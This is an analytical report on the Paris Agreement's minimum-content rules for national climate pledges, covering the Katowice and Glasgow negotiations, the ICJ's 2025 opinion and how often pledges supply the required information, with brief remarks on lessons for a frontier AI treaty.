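# Minimum-content rules for self-set national pledges: the Paris rulebook and what a frontier AI treaty could take from it

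## Self-set pledges and rules about what a pledge must say

A minimum-content rule is an international rule about what a national document must contain. It specifies which items the state has to cover, such as a starting point, a time frame or a method of measurement, so that other governments can understand the document and later check it against what happened. The state still decides how much it will do, by when and by what means.

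The Paris Agreement, the climate treaty adopted on 12 December 2015, depends on rules of this kind. It belongs to the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and aims to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The treaty has only 29 articles, and its drafters left much of the detail to the CMA, the meeting of the states that have joined it (the Parties). *General Issues in Elaborating the Paris Rulebook* (Bodansky and Rajamani, 2018) describes the follow-up work as the negotiation of more detailed rules on transparency, accounting, compliance and other matters, "known colloquially as the Paris 'rulebook'". The Parties adopted most of the rulebook at Katowice, Poland, in December 2018 and completed it at Glasgow in 2021. Decision 4/CMA.1 is the part that governs the content of climate pledges.

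### The pledge cycle

Under UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each Party prepares, communicates and maintains a nationally determined contribution (NDC), or climate pledge, which is a climate plan with targets that the Party sets for itself. No other state or international body approves it. The Party must file a new pledge every five years, which the secretariat enters in a public registry, and must pursue measures at home "with the aim of achieving" what it has pledged. Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the Party's "highest possible ambition". Between rounds, a Party may adjust its pledge with a view to raising its ambition.

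Between pledges, each Party regularly submits an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its pledge. International experts review these reports, and the Party discusses its progress with the other Parties. Every five years, starting in 2023, the Parties also hold a global stocktake, in which they assess their collective progress but do not grade individual countries. The outcome is supposed to inform the next round of pledges, which Parties file nine to twelve months before the relevant CMA session so that the secretariat can write a synthesis.

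The treaty includes a stocktake because self-set pledges may not add up to the common goal. In the decision adopting the treaty, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), governments noted "with concern" that the pledges made by then would lead to annual emissions of about 55 gigatonnes in 2030, but that holding warming below 2 °C required cutting them to 40. The treaty has no penalties to help close that gap, and its compliance committee works in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. Pressure on a government that falls behind therefore has to come from other governments and its own citizens, who need to be able to see what it is doing.

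### One promise under three designs

What others can learn from a pledge depends on how the treaty treats it. For example, a hypothetical state emitted 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2015. Its forecasters expect 140 million tonnes in 2035 without new policies, and its government is willing to promise a 20 per cent cut.

| Design | What the text contains | What a foreign reader can work out |
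|---|---|---|
| Free pledge | "We will cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2035." | Either 80 million tonnes (20 per cent below 2015) or 112 million (20 per cent below the forecast). The reader cannot tell which, or which gases and sectors count. |
| Pledge with required content | The same 20 per cent, with its starting point (the forecast of 140 million tonnes), the period, the gases and sectors, and the forecasting method. | 112 million tonnes, which is 12 per cent more than in 2015, on a forecast whose assumptions the reader can dispute. |
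| Internationally set target | A treaty annex lists the state with a limit of 80 million tonnes. | 80 million tonnes, and a breach of the treaty if the state exceeds it. |

The required content in the second row does not make the pledge any stronger. The government still plans to let emissions rise, but it can no longer let readers mistake 112 million tonnes for 80 million.

The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that preceded Paris, followed the third design. It set binding targets for 37 developed states and economies in transition and for the European Union, averaging 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, but none for developing countries. It has no commitment period after 2020. The Paris Agreement covers rich and poor states alike, and it achieved that breadth by letting each Party pick its own number. Werksman (2019), in *International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*,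 described the result as a binding treaty that mixes "top-down" elements with "bottom-up" flexibility. Each Party chooses its own pledge, but the treaty requires it to file, explain and account for that pledge.

### How a later decision can bind

Those duties raise a legal question because states ratified the Paris Agreement but not decision 4/CMA.1, which their delegates adopted at a conference three years later, and a conference decision does not automatically have the force of a treaty. The International Court of Justice addressed this in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that a decision can create binding obligations where the treaty provides for this, and gave Article 4, paragraph 8, of the Paris Agreement as an example. It also said that a decision can express the Parties' agreement on what the treaty's words mean, and anyone interpreting the treaty must then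 take that agreement into account.

By ratifying the Paris Agreement, each state accepted under Article 4, paragraph 8, that when it communicates a pledge it "shall provide the information necessary for clarity, transparency and understanding", in accordance with the CMA's relevant decisions. The CMA specified that information in UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section*, which is the text of decision 4/CMA.1. In paragraph 7, the Parties decided that they "shall provide" the information listed under seven headings in Annex I with their second and later pledges. Accounting works the same way. Article 4, paragraph 13, obliges Parties to account for their pledges in accordance with CMA guidance, and in paragraph 13 of the decision they agreed that they "shall account" in accordance with Annex II. The treaty therefore makes this guidance compulsory, even though the word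 normally means optional advice.

In 2015 governments agreed that the information accompanying a pledge "may include, as appropriate" a series of items. The 2018 rules cover the same ground in far more detail under seven headings, and they replace "may" with "shall". That change applies in full only from the second pledge onward. For first pledges, the CMA "strongly encourages" Parties to provide the information, and Parties could choose whether to follow the accounting guidance.

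Because Article 4, paragraph 8 refers to "any relevant decisions", a state that joined in 2016 accepted a list of required information that did not yet exist and that the Parties can rewrite without a new round of ratification. The Parties have scheduled a review of the information and accounting rules to begin in 2027, with a decision due in 2028.

The Court classed the duties to prepare, communicate and account for pledges as obligations of result, so a Party that does not do all of these things breaches the treaty. The duty to pursue measures at home is an obligation of conduct, so a Party that makes its best efforts but misses its target has not breached it. A Party cannot comply by filing an empty document, because the Court held that the content of a pledge also counts towards compliance.

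The opinion goes further than a minimum-content rule would suggest. Some governments had argued that each Party could define the content of its own pledge. The Court disagreed, partly because the duties to inform and account "would be meaningless if the parties had unfettered discretion" in setting their pledges. It also relied on the treaty's language about progression and highest ambition, and on states' general duty to prevent serious environmental harm. The opinion is advisory and does not bind states as a judgment would. Still, it gives governments some reason for caution if they accept a duty to explain their pledges in the belief that the content remains wholly their choice.

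### The words that loosen the duty

Negotiators softened nearly every firm verb in the decision with a qualifying phrase, and the phrases do different work.

Parties owe the Annex I information "as applicable to their nationally determined contributions". This condition seems reasonable because some items do not fit every pledge. A pledge that consists of a building code, for example, may lack the reference year and the value for that year that a percentage emissions cut has, so the Party gives "other relevant information" instead. The decision does not name anyone to determine which items apply, so each Party initially decides for itself and can treat an item it would rather not disclose as inapplicable.

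"As appropriate" leaves more room, because it depends on a judgement about what is suitable. A Party describes its reference point "including, as appropriate, a base year", and the same qualifier covers what it must report about its institutions and public participation. "Strive to" creates a duty of effort. Under the accounting guidance, Parties "strive to include all categories of anthropogenic emissions and removals" (those that humans cause) in their pledges. A Party that tries to include its forests but leaves them out has met this duty. But the negotiators also set two firmer expectations, that a Party keep counting any source it has once included and that it explain why it has excluded any others.

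The Court's opinion gives indirect help on whether a duty with such gaps still binds. The Court found that two phrases in the parent Convention, "give full consideration" and "take full account", allow some discretion, which "does not detract from their character as legally binding obligations". A closer parallel is Article 7, paragraph 9, of the Paris Agreement, which provides that each Party "shall, as appropriate" engage in adaptation planning. The Court held that this too imposes a binding obligation. Neither passage concerns decision 4/CMA.1, so the inference is by analogy, though a fairly strong one. If it holds, a Party that ignored the whole list when filing its second pledge would be in breach, but it would be very hard to fault a Party that skipped one item and called it inapplicable.

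### Prescription and discretion

Before Katowice, the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a US think tank, advised that Parties would need to "appropriately balance national discretion and international guidance" in each area of the rulebook (C2ES 2018). In their legal analysis, *The Paris Rulebook*, Rajamani and Bodansky (2019) describe the outcome as a balance between international prescriptiveness and national discretion, and ask how far the rules limit that discretion, instil discipline, and generate ambition and accountability. They examine this balance in three choices that have troubled climate negotiations for decades: how detailed the rules are, how far they are legally binding, and how far they differ between countries.

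Negotiators can trade these choices against one another, so it helps to consider them separately. Annex I is detailed, at some three pages of items. The obligation to provide this information is strongly worded, but the qualifier "as applicable" weakens it. The list is the same for all Parties, but it makes room for the least developed countries and small island states, which under the treaty may file "strategies, plans and actions" where others file targets. A state that dislikes one choice can seek relief in another. It might accept a long list, for example, because "as applicable" follows it. Even the name was delicate, as Rajamani and Bodansky show by pointing to the United Nations press release on the Katowice outcome, which refers to "the adopted guidelines package, called the 'rulebook' by some".

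They use a comparison with courts to show how discretion and discipline can coexist. A Party must explain why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious, just as judges must give reasons for their decisions, which allows others to argue that the reasoning is faulty. The judge still decides, but a bad decision becomes easier to attack, provided that someone reads the reasons and cares to attack them.

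That proviso affects how far the argument can be relied on. Rajamani and Bodansky published in September 2019, nine months after Katowice, so they could assess the rules as written but hardly their effects. C2ES had proposed a more demanding measure of success, the degree to which the rulebook "instills confidence that progress is being made". A well-balanced text could fail that test if Parties used all the discretion it allowed and accepted little of its discipline.

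### Parties, and the United States

The duties apply only to Parties. There were 194 on 27 January 2026, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's overview page, *The Paris Agreement*. The European Union is a Party in its own right, alongside its member states. The treaty allows no reservations, so a government cannot join and decline the information duty, but it can stay out or leave. A Party may give notice of withdrawal at any time once the treaty has been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later.

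The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. It first left under President Trump's first administration and rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP). The UN Secretary-General received notice of the second withdrawal on 27 January 2025 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025), and it took effect on 27 January 2026. Since then the United States, the second-largest emitter today and the largest historically, has had no duty under the Agreement to file a pledge, let alone one that covers the items in Annex I. *The United States Exits Paris Agreement*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists Iran and Libya among the other countries outside the treaty.

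The parent Convention still requires the United States to publish emission inventories and national programmes. That will end on 27 February 2027, under a further notice in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). This second exit makes a return harder, because only Parties to the Convention can join the Paris Agreement. A later administration would have to rejoin the Convention first. The United States could still attend CMA meetings as an observer, as any member of the United Nations can, but it could not take part in decisions. It would also keep some obligations, since the Court found that the duties to prevent significant harm to the climate system and to co-operate in protecting the environment are part of customary international law, which does not depend on membership of any treaty.

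This design is worth studying for a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A state that would refuse an international limit on what its companies may build might still agree to publish a national policy that covers a common list of items. Its drafters would have to decide what belongs on the list and how much of it governments could avoid by using phrases like "as appropriate".

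## How states negotiated the Katowice and Glasgow rules

In the 2015 decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement, governments called for guidance on the "features" of pledges, the information that should come with them, and how to account for them. They settled the guidance on information and accounting at Katowice in December 2018 but have still not agreed on features.

Much of the public account of who wanted what comes from Third World Network, a Malaysian advocacy group that is evidently sympathetic to developing countries. Raman's *The key decisions on the Paris Agreement implementation rules* summarized Katowice for the network four days after the decisions passed. Raman's judgments about who won need some caution, but readers can compare the positions the paper describes with the drafts.

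### One list or two

Developed countries, led by the United States, wanted every Party to provide the same set of information. A large bloc of developing countries, led by the Like-minded Developing Countries (LMDC), a group that includes China and India, wanted a fixed set of items for developed countries and the freedom for developing countries to choose the items that suited them. The LMDC argued that the two groups make different kinds of pledge, since the Paris Agreement expects economy-wide cuts from developed countries now and from developing countries only over time. The Umbrella Group, a coalition of non-EU developed countries that included the United States, replied that two sets of rules contradicted the Agreement and would "hinder rather than build trust among Parties".

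The Parties settled on one list, which each of them must follow "as applicable" to its pledge. The qualifier depends on the type of pledge, not the type of country, so a developing state with an economy-wide percentage target must provide the same items as Canada does for a target of the same kind. The LMDC had asked for a stronger distinction between rich and poor countries. Raman read the qualifier as preserving that distinction, because the decision also recalls the treaty's different expectations of the two groups, but this reading is only partly right.

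The delayed start probably made the single list easier to accept. Raman pointed out that the duty starts with the second pledge and most first pledges ran from 2021 to 2030, so most governments would have to follow the list only in pledges covering 2031 onward.

States had a similar argument over the reporting rules. Some developing countries rejected common guidelines altogether, arguing that their capacities differed. Developed countries would accept lighter rules for those that needed them if the concessions were "bounded", while developing countries insisted on deciding for themselves what they needed. The Parties agreed that each developing country would decide for itself whether it needed flexibility, but could use it only where a provision specifically allowed it.

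### Whether a pledge covers more than emissions

States found it harder to agree on what a pledge should cover. Developed countries held that Article 4 of the treaty, which requires states to file pledges, concerned only mitigation (cuts in emissions). The LMDC and some other developing countries relied on Article 3, which also links pledges to adaptation (coping with a changing climate) and to the finance, technology and training that richer countries provide. According to Third World Network's *Belem Climate Updates Nov 2025* (2025), the LMDC had already won this point in Paris. Raman is more guarded, describing a compromise that left Article 4 ambiguous.

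The duty to provide information would extend to finance if pledges included it. A draft from the Polish presidency dated 14 December, the day before adoption, shows how detailed that information could have been. In UNFCCC's *The Katowice Texts*, square brackets mark wording that states had not agreed. Under one bracketed heading, a developed country would have stated how much finance it would provide over the next two and five years, through which channels, and why the money counted as new and additional. Developing countries would have stated how much they needed. The table compares that draft with the adopted wording in C2ES's June 2024 paper, *Features and Normative Requirements for Nationally Determined Contributions*.

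| Subject | Draft of 14 December 2018 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Support for developing countries | Five bracketed headings on support, finance, technology, capacity-building and needs | No heading; Parties "may provide other information" |
| Adaptation | A bracketed heading of its own | Only adaptation or economic diversification that also cuts emissions, under the heading on planning |
| Accounting | Bracketed sections on adaptation and support | Emissions and removals only |
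| Use of international carbon markets and other cooperation | A bracketed item | Kept, "if applicable" |
| Review of the information and accounting rules | Start in 2024, decision in 2026 | Start in 2027, decision in 2028 |

Developed countries thus kept finance out of the common list. Developing countries obtained a statement that the guidance is "without prejudice" to other components, so any Party may include its adaptation plans or financial needs in its pledge, but Annex I has no item on how to present them. By contrast, the duty to provide the emissions information had no brackets of its own in the draft, only those around the whole decision. Negotiators had apparently settled on a single list before they settled its scope.

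Developed countries did accept detailed rules on finance in other documents. Their transparency reports must indicate which resources are new and additional and how they determined this. Raman called this requirement "a clear win for developing countries". Developed countries therefore resisted making finance part of the pledge more than they resisted disclosing it.

The Parties dropped a proposal to measure fairness in the global stocktake. The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, had proposed indicators such as historical responsibility for emissions and equitable access to sustainable development. The Umbrella Group strongly opposed this approach, and the United States wanted the word "equity" only in the preamble. Equity did enter several operative paragraphs, but without these indicators. Instead, the stocktake draws partly on the fairness considerations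 that Parties communicate in their own pledges.

States also disagreed about how long a pledge should last. Developed countries preferred a common time frame, while some developing countries wanted to choose between five and ten years. At Katowice the Parties agreed to apply common time frames from 2031 but did not set their length. They returned to the question at Glasgow in 2021. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) describes the result as ten-year pledges updated every five years. This overstates how firm the outcome was, since C2ES lists the 2035 end date for pledges filed in 2025 as something Parties are called on or encouraged to adopt.

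### The unresolved question of "features"

The Paris Agreement does not use the word "features" for pledges, and the CMA has never defined it. C2ES reports that most people take it to mean the characteristics of a pledge. Unlike an information rule, guidance on features could tell a state what kind of pledge to make. For example, a government whose pledge covers only its power sector can satisfy the information rule by saying so, but it would not meet a rule that every pledge must cover the whole economy.

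At Katowice, negotiators could agree on only one feature of pledges, that they are nationally determined. The Parties therefore noted that the treaty already outlines the features and deferred further guidance to 2024. The 14 December draft already contained the paragraphs on both points, again without brackets of their own, so by then the presidency was not expecting a substantive answer.

C2ES suggested several topics for the resumed talks, including absolute emission targets, separate targets for reductions and removals, and clearer conditions for pledges that depend partly on foreign support. Such guidance could have affected many governments, since by C2ES's count only 44 per cent of pledges had economy-wide targets covering all greenhouse gases, and 66 per cent covered all sectors. At CMA 6 in Baku in November 2024, the Parties deferred the matter again, to CMA 8.

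Countries discussed the "features" of national pledges at Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, as Chatterjee (2026) reported in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and New Zealand wanted features that would make future pledges quantifiable and comparable. Two groups of developing states, the Alliance of Small Island States and the Least Developed Countries, took the same side. They argued that, with warming set to pass 1.5 °C, governments needed to be able to assess each other's emission cuts.

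China, speaking for the LMDC, answered that the task was to compile features already in the treaty. It said that comparing pledges would be "intrusive" and that the talks should not become an exercise in "teaching Parties how to formulate their NDCs". It added that the existing information rules helped Parties present their pledges transparently. Zimbabwe, for the African Group, and Saudi Arabia, for the Arab Group, also saw no need for new guidance.

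Egypt had a more specific objection to requiring pledges "aligned" with 1.5 °C. It said that nobody had defined the term, and that defining it would mean working out each country's fair share from its historical responsibility. It added that Parties could adopt the most complicated features and "still have no ambition". This is a fair point, but it does not answer the demand for comparability, because governments can recognise a weak pledge more easily when they can compare it with their own.

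The International Court of Justice said in a 2025 opinion that states do not have unfettered discretion over their pledges, but this did not end the deadlock. China said the opinion went far beyond the Paris Agreement, and Egypt said it did not justify new features.

The Parties could not agree on whether or when to continue the talks. The two officials chairing them proposed continuing at CMA 9 in 2027. Various developing countries wanted to close the item at Antalya, while developed countries wanted to resume in June 2027. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the talks ended without consensus, so a procedural rule automatically put the item on the next session's agenda. The conference's main political text also failed. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) attributes its rejection to the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable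 nations, although Parties adopted many other items.

### The dispute over tables at Glasgow

The Katowice transparency guidelines set out what Parties must report, but Parties still had to agree on the tables for reporting it. Two drafts from Glasgow, issued about 31 hours apart, show three disputes near the end of the conference. The first, UNFCCC's *Methodological issues relating to the enhanced transparency framework for action and support* (2021), dates from the early hours of 11 November. The second, UNFCCC's *Methodological issues* draft of 12 November, came out on the last scheduled day.

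One dispute concerned sectoral background tables, which hold the detailed data behind the totals in an emissions inventory, such as how much fuel an industry burned. The proposed compromise was to adopt the full set of tables while recording that the Katowice guidelines had not made the background tables mandatory. Developed countries would still be bound by a principle of "no backsliding", so they could not report less than before. This wording was in brackets in both drafts.

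Negotiators also disagreed about the structured summary, in which a Party sets out the indicators, definitions and methods it uses to track its pledge. The Katowice guidelines required this information in "a narrative and common tabular format, as applicable". A bracketed passage in the Glasgow drafts would have let a Party use another format, including narrative, instead of the table. That would have made comparison much harder, because readers would have had to search each country's prose for the same facts. Bracketed notes in the 11 November draft would have kept the table but let a Party remove rows that did not apply to its pledge.

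The argument over flexibility was about whether a reader would be able to see a gap. On 11 November there were three options:

- no text on the subject at all;
- a menu that let developing countries needing flexibility leave out empty rows, columns and whole tables, collapse them, or mark them "FX" for flexibility;
- the FX mark alone, with any necessary explanation.

By 12 November the presidency had dropped the option of no text. Its new first option let a country collapse rows or columns only if every cell contained FX, and required the country to explain how it had applied the relevant flexibility provision. Readers would then know that data were missing and under which provision. The rival option still let countries leave out empty rows and tables, and now linked this to protecting confidential business and military information.

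The Parties adopted the common tables on 13 November in decision 5/CMA.3, with FX as one of the permitted entries. In substance, the compromise on flexibility was that a Party could have a lighter reporting duty, but its report would show where it did less.

### The coming reviews

Negotiators will soon face several of these arguments again. The features item returns to the agenda in 2027, when the review of the information and accounting rules begins. C2ES had warned that the two could overlap. The review is due to end in 2028, and the Parties must also review the transparency guidelines by that year. They hold the second global stocktake in 2028 as well.

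The Katowice delay will give Parties far more evidence for the review. Under the draft timetable, they would have started it in 2024, before most had filed a pledge under the compulsory list or a first transparency report. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for Antalya that the Parties never adopted, counted 167 new pledges by 18 November 2026 and 140 first transparency reports. A decision in 2028 would also come in time for the pledges due in 2030.

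### Which content rules states accepted

At Katowice, states accepted long, technical lists of items to report when the items described a target they had already chosen. Even the countries that had wanted separate rules agreed to report their reference points, coverage and methods, once each Party could judge which items applied to it. States resisted rules on what a pledge must contain. Developed countries did not want their finance to become part of the pledge, while the LMDC and its allies did not want a common form that would let others rank their emission targets. Common time frames are a partial exception, since they shape the pledge, but the Parties agreed to the principle before they agreed on a length.

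The drafts show which wording disappeared but not what states received in exchange, so explaining any particular cut requires some inference. Lack of administrative capacity probably does not explain the resistance to features, because the small island states and least developed countries have some of the smallest administrations and wanted more comparable pledges. They may also have had less to lose, because the treaty allows them a looser form of pledge.

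## The list of information every climate pledge must contain

The seven headings in Annex I of decision 4/CMA.1 repeat, in the same order, the subjects that governments listed in 2015 as ones a pledge "may" cover. The UNFCCC's text of the decision has 30 lettered items under these headings. Under the 2015 wording, a state promising to cut emissions 30 per cent below their 2010 level could explain its starting point just by naming the year. It must now also state how much it emitted in 2010, the source of that figure and the circumstances in which it might revise the figure.

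| Heading | What the Party must state | What it still decides | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference point | A starting year or other starting point, the quantity at that point, the target as a number, data sources, and when it may revise the figures | The quantity to measure, the starting point and the size of the target | The target in tonnes, against later emission inventories |
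| 2. Time frame | Start and end dates, and whether the target covers one year or several | The type of target and, largely, the dates | Which years' emissions count |
| 3. Scope and coverage | The sectors, gases and carbon stores covered, and how it has considered including the rest | What to cover | Omissions, and whether a later pledge drops something |
| 4. Planning process | How it prepared the pledge, and how the global stocktake informed it | Whom to consult and how to respond to the stocktake | Claims about consultation, mainly by the people concerned |
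| 5. Assumptions and methods | How it counts emissions and removals, how it builds any forecast, and whether it intends to use international carbon markets | The assumptions and, within agreed rules, the methods | The calculation, which an outside analyst can repeat |
| 6. Fairness and ambition | Why it considers the pledge fair and ambitious | The standard of fairness | The reasoning, but not against any agreed standard |
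| 7. Contribution to the goal | How the pledge contributes to the Convention's objective and the temperature goal | The yardstick | The claim, against independent studies |

Some headings are much easier to verify than others. Anyone with an emissions inventory can check a target in tonnes, but states have not agreed on how to measure a fair share or a sufficient contribution to the 1.5 °C goal. The planning heading falls in between. A foreign government can do little to verify who attended a consultation, but an Indigenous group that a ministry claims to have consulted can publicly deny it.

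Annex I also covers pledges in which the emission cuts are by-products of other plans, as when an oil exporter expands its tourism industry or a coastal state plants mangroves against storms. A Party making such a pledge must describe the specific projects and explain how it considered the economic and social effects of climate measures.

### Details that change what a target means

Several items that look clerical can alter a target substantially. One is the item on revising the reference figures, because governments recalculate past emissions when they find better data. If a state puts its 2010 emissions at 200 million tonnes and promises a 30 per cent cut, its target is 140 million. If it then discovers previously missed methane leaks and raises the 2010 figure to 210 million, the same percentage allows 147 million. When a Party has stated in advance when it may update its figures, others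 can use that statement to distinguish such a correction from a quiet loosening of the target.

The choice between a single-year and a multi-year target has a larger effect. Suppose two states each emit 100 million tonnes in 2030 and promise to emit 70 million in 2035. One cuts 6 million tonnes every year and emits 410 million over the five years. The other makes no cuts until the last year and emits 470 million. Both have kept a single-year promise, but the second has emitted 60 million tonnes more. A Party may choose either type of target, but it must state which one it has chosen.

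The effect of a pledge measured against a forecast depends on how the government builds the forecast. If a state that emits 100 million tonnes a year assumes annual growth of 2 per cent, it will forecast emissions of 122 million tonnes in ten years, and a 20 per cent cut from that forecast will leave it at about 98 million, slightly below today's level. If it assumes 3 per cent, the forecast rises to 134 million and the same cut leaves it at about 108 million, above today's level. Heading 5 therefore covers the parameters, definitions, data sources and models behind any baseline.

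Forests and other land affect both scope and method, because growing trees remove carbon dioxide from the air. UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (November 2025) estimated that, under the latest pledges, global emissions in 2035 would be on average 12 per cent below their 2019 level with land use and forests in the total, and 7 per cent below without them. A Party that counts its forests must also explain, where applicable, how it treats wildfires and other natural disturbances, the carbon that remains in timber products, and the effect of a forest's age on how much carbon it absorbs. A government might leave out the emissions from a severe fire season because it could not have prevented them, but with this explanation readers would at least know that its figures exclude the fires.

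Parties must also say whether they intend to use voluntary cooperation under Article 6 of the treaty, which lets one country pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own target. Otherwise readers could not tell whether a country that promised to halve its emissions would make all the cuts at home.

Annex I has no item on conditions, which is probably its largest gap. Many developing countries promise a basic cut and a deeper one if they receive foreign support. The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports the secretariat's estimate that pledges from 154 Parties would cut global emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or by 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets. Scientists estimate that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would take a cut of roughly 60 per cent. A third of the 9 per cent cut thus depends on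 promises whose conditions governments do not have to explain in any common form. C2ES had proposed clearer conditions as a topic for the talks on features, which remain unresolved.

### The European Union's and China's targets for 2035

In September 2025 the European Union and China each announced a target for 2035 at a United Nations summit. Comparing the two announcements shows how much of the information on the list a headline target can omit. Annex I applies to the formal pledges, which both filed by 9 November, so the announcements do not show whether either Party complied.

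Hindustan Times' *UN assessment finds nations delaying crucial climate action* (2025) reports that the EU submitted a "statement of intent" proposing to cut net emissions by 66.25 to 72.5 per cent from 1990 levels. The statement gives the base year, the end year and a numerical target. The range is wide, since emissions would be about 23 per cent higher at the weaker end than at the stronger end. But the EU's inventories record its 1990 emissions, so anyone can convert both ends into tonnes.

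The other headings require information that the EU's headline target does not provide. "Net" means that the EU subtracts what its forests and other land absorb, so under scope and methods it has to identify the carbon stores it counts and explain how it treats fires and timber. Under planning, it has to describe how the stocktake informed its decision. It also has to set out the terms on which it and its 27 member states act together, because they file one joint pledge and other governments could not otherwise work out which state was responsible for a shortfall. The EU writes its own statements on fairness and the temperature goal, and readers cannot judge either from a percentage alone.

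China's announcement was less specific about its baseline. President Xi Jinping pledged to cut economy-wide net emissions by 7 to 10 per cent "from peak levels". This range is much narrower than the EU's, but the announcement as reported gave neither the year nor the size of the peak, and nobody can identify a peak with confidence until emissions have fallen for some time. For illustration, a peak of 14 billion tonnes would leave between 12.6 and 13.0 billion in 2035, and a peak of 15 billion would leave between 13.5 and 13.95 billion. The uncertainty about the peak would then affect 2035 emissions more than the range in the pledge.

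Annex I allows a Party to measure its pledge from an emissions peak, since it permits an "other starting point", but it calls for the quantity at that point. A government that did not yet know the figure could give a provisional one and explain when it would revise it, as the item on revisions allows. A Party that left the quantity out would have to argue that the item was not "applicable" to its pledge, which is hard to defend for a percentage cut.

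China also pledged to raise the share of non-fossil fuels in its energy consumption to over 30 per cent. For targets like this, which do not measure greenhouse gases, Annex I covers the assumptions and methods behind the number. They matter here because statisticians can count a unit of hydroelectricity either as one unit of energy or as the two or three units of energy in the coal that a power station would have burned to produce it. The second method gives a much higher non-fossil share for the same power system.

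### How many pledges contain the information

Every year the secretariat publishes a synthesis of the pledges, with the Katowice guidance as its general framework. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covers the 64 pledges that 64 Parties filed between 1 January 2024 and 30 September 2025. The secretariat found that 91 per cent of these Parties, or 58, provided the information necessary for clarity, transparency and understanding. The other six did not, although all of them gave information on other matters, such as gender or forests.

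It is unclear how demanding the test was. The sentence that gives the figure cites the treaty and paragraph 27 of the 2015 decision, which contains the old "may include, as appropriate" wording, but not Annex I. Given their framework, the staff may well have looked for the newer items, but a Party could satisfy the 2015 wording with far less. The figure also records only whether Parties provided information, not how good it was, so a page on how a government built its forecast and a single vague line could both count.

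The sample was also small. The 64 Parties produced about 30 per cent of global emissions in 2019, and China, India and the EU had not yet filed. The secretariat warned against drawing wide-ranging global conclusions from the sample. Governments that file early probably also take more care over the form of their pledges, so the 91 per cent may overstate what the rest would do. The November 2025 update extended the count to 113 Parties with 69 per cent of emissions. It revised the emissions estimates but not the 91 per cent.

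The sample has since grown. The United Nations Development Programme's *What third-generation NDCs mean for global climate action* counts 128 Parties with about 78 per cent of emissions by the end of 2025. *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), from the UAE news agency WAM, gives 154 Parties by 31 August 2026, but only around 70 per cent of emissions. The share probably fell because the later count leaves out the United States, whose pledge the Biden administration had filed in December 2024.

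Annex I requires each Party to explain how the outcomes of the global stocktake informed its pledge. In the 2025 sample, 88 per cent of Parties indicated that the first stocktake had informed their pledges and 80 per cent explained how, so about five governments claimed an influence without describing it. Among the 143 Parties that had filed by 1 June 2026, the shares were 90 and 83 per cent, according to UNFCCC's *Progress made in implementing the outcomes of the global stocktake* (2026). For the 154 Parties at the end of August, WAM again gives the first share as 90 per cent.

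Even the small rise to June may come from how pledges were counted. The EU's joint pledge is one document covering 28 Parties, nearly a fifth of the June sample. If it was among the pledges that explained the stocktake's influence, and the secretariat counted it 28 times, then counting each document once gives about 87 and 79 per cent, almost exactly the 2025 figures. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that early filers were not unusually diligent on this item, so the 91 per cent may also hold in a larger group.

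The explanations concentrated on emissions. By June 2026, 76 per cent covered the stocktake's outcomes on mitigation and 49 per cent covered its outcomes on finance and other support. Only 29 per cent covered adaptation, and 8 per cent loss and damage, meaning the harm that climate change causes despite efforts to cope with it. The stocktake dealt with all of these subjects, so governments evidently chose which outcomes to address, as the item allows.

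The failed Antalya draft from UNFCCC would have recognised the 2026 synthesis and its finding of a "positive uptake" of the stocktake's outcomes in pledges. "Uptake" may be too strong a word for what the secretariat counted, because a ministry can set its target first and mention the stocktake afterwards, and its pledge will look the same as one that the stocktake changed. In the 2025 sample, 75 per cent of Parties gave quantitative targets relevant to global efforts such as tripling renewable energy capacity, but only 47 per cent of those Parties, about 35 per cent of the whole sample, referred directly to a specific effort or option. The others may have set their targets for reasons unrelated to the stocktake.

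### Whether the list made the difference

Crediting the list with these results would require knowing what pledges contained before it became compulsory. No clean comparison is possible, because the CMA had already encouraged Parties to follow the list in their first pledges and in updates filed by 2020. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) and the following year's edition (UNFCCC, 2024) each covered 168 pledges from 195 Parties, including 153 new or updated pledges from 180 Parties. The secretariat organised its review around the guidance in those years as well. Governments therefore had years to practise before the duty applied. They would probably also have put a base year next to a percentage target without any rule, as many did before Katowice.

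The secretariat's 2025 synthesis compared the previous and new pledges of the same 64 Parties on several subjects, which allows a rough test of whether the list drove the changes. If it did, coverage of the subjects in Annex I should have increased more than coverage of the subjects it omits.

| Subject | Covered by Annex I? | Previous pledges | New pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to use, or possibly use, cooperation under Article 6 | Yes | 64% | 89% |
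| More attention to Indigenous peoples and local communities | Partly, as engagement in planning | 66% | 72% |
| Economy-wide target | No, the Party need only state its coverage | 81% | 89% |
| Children and youth | No | 61% | 88% |
| Loss and damage, among Parties with an adaptation component | No | 68% | 94% |

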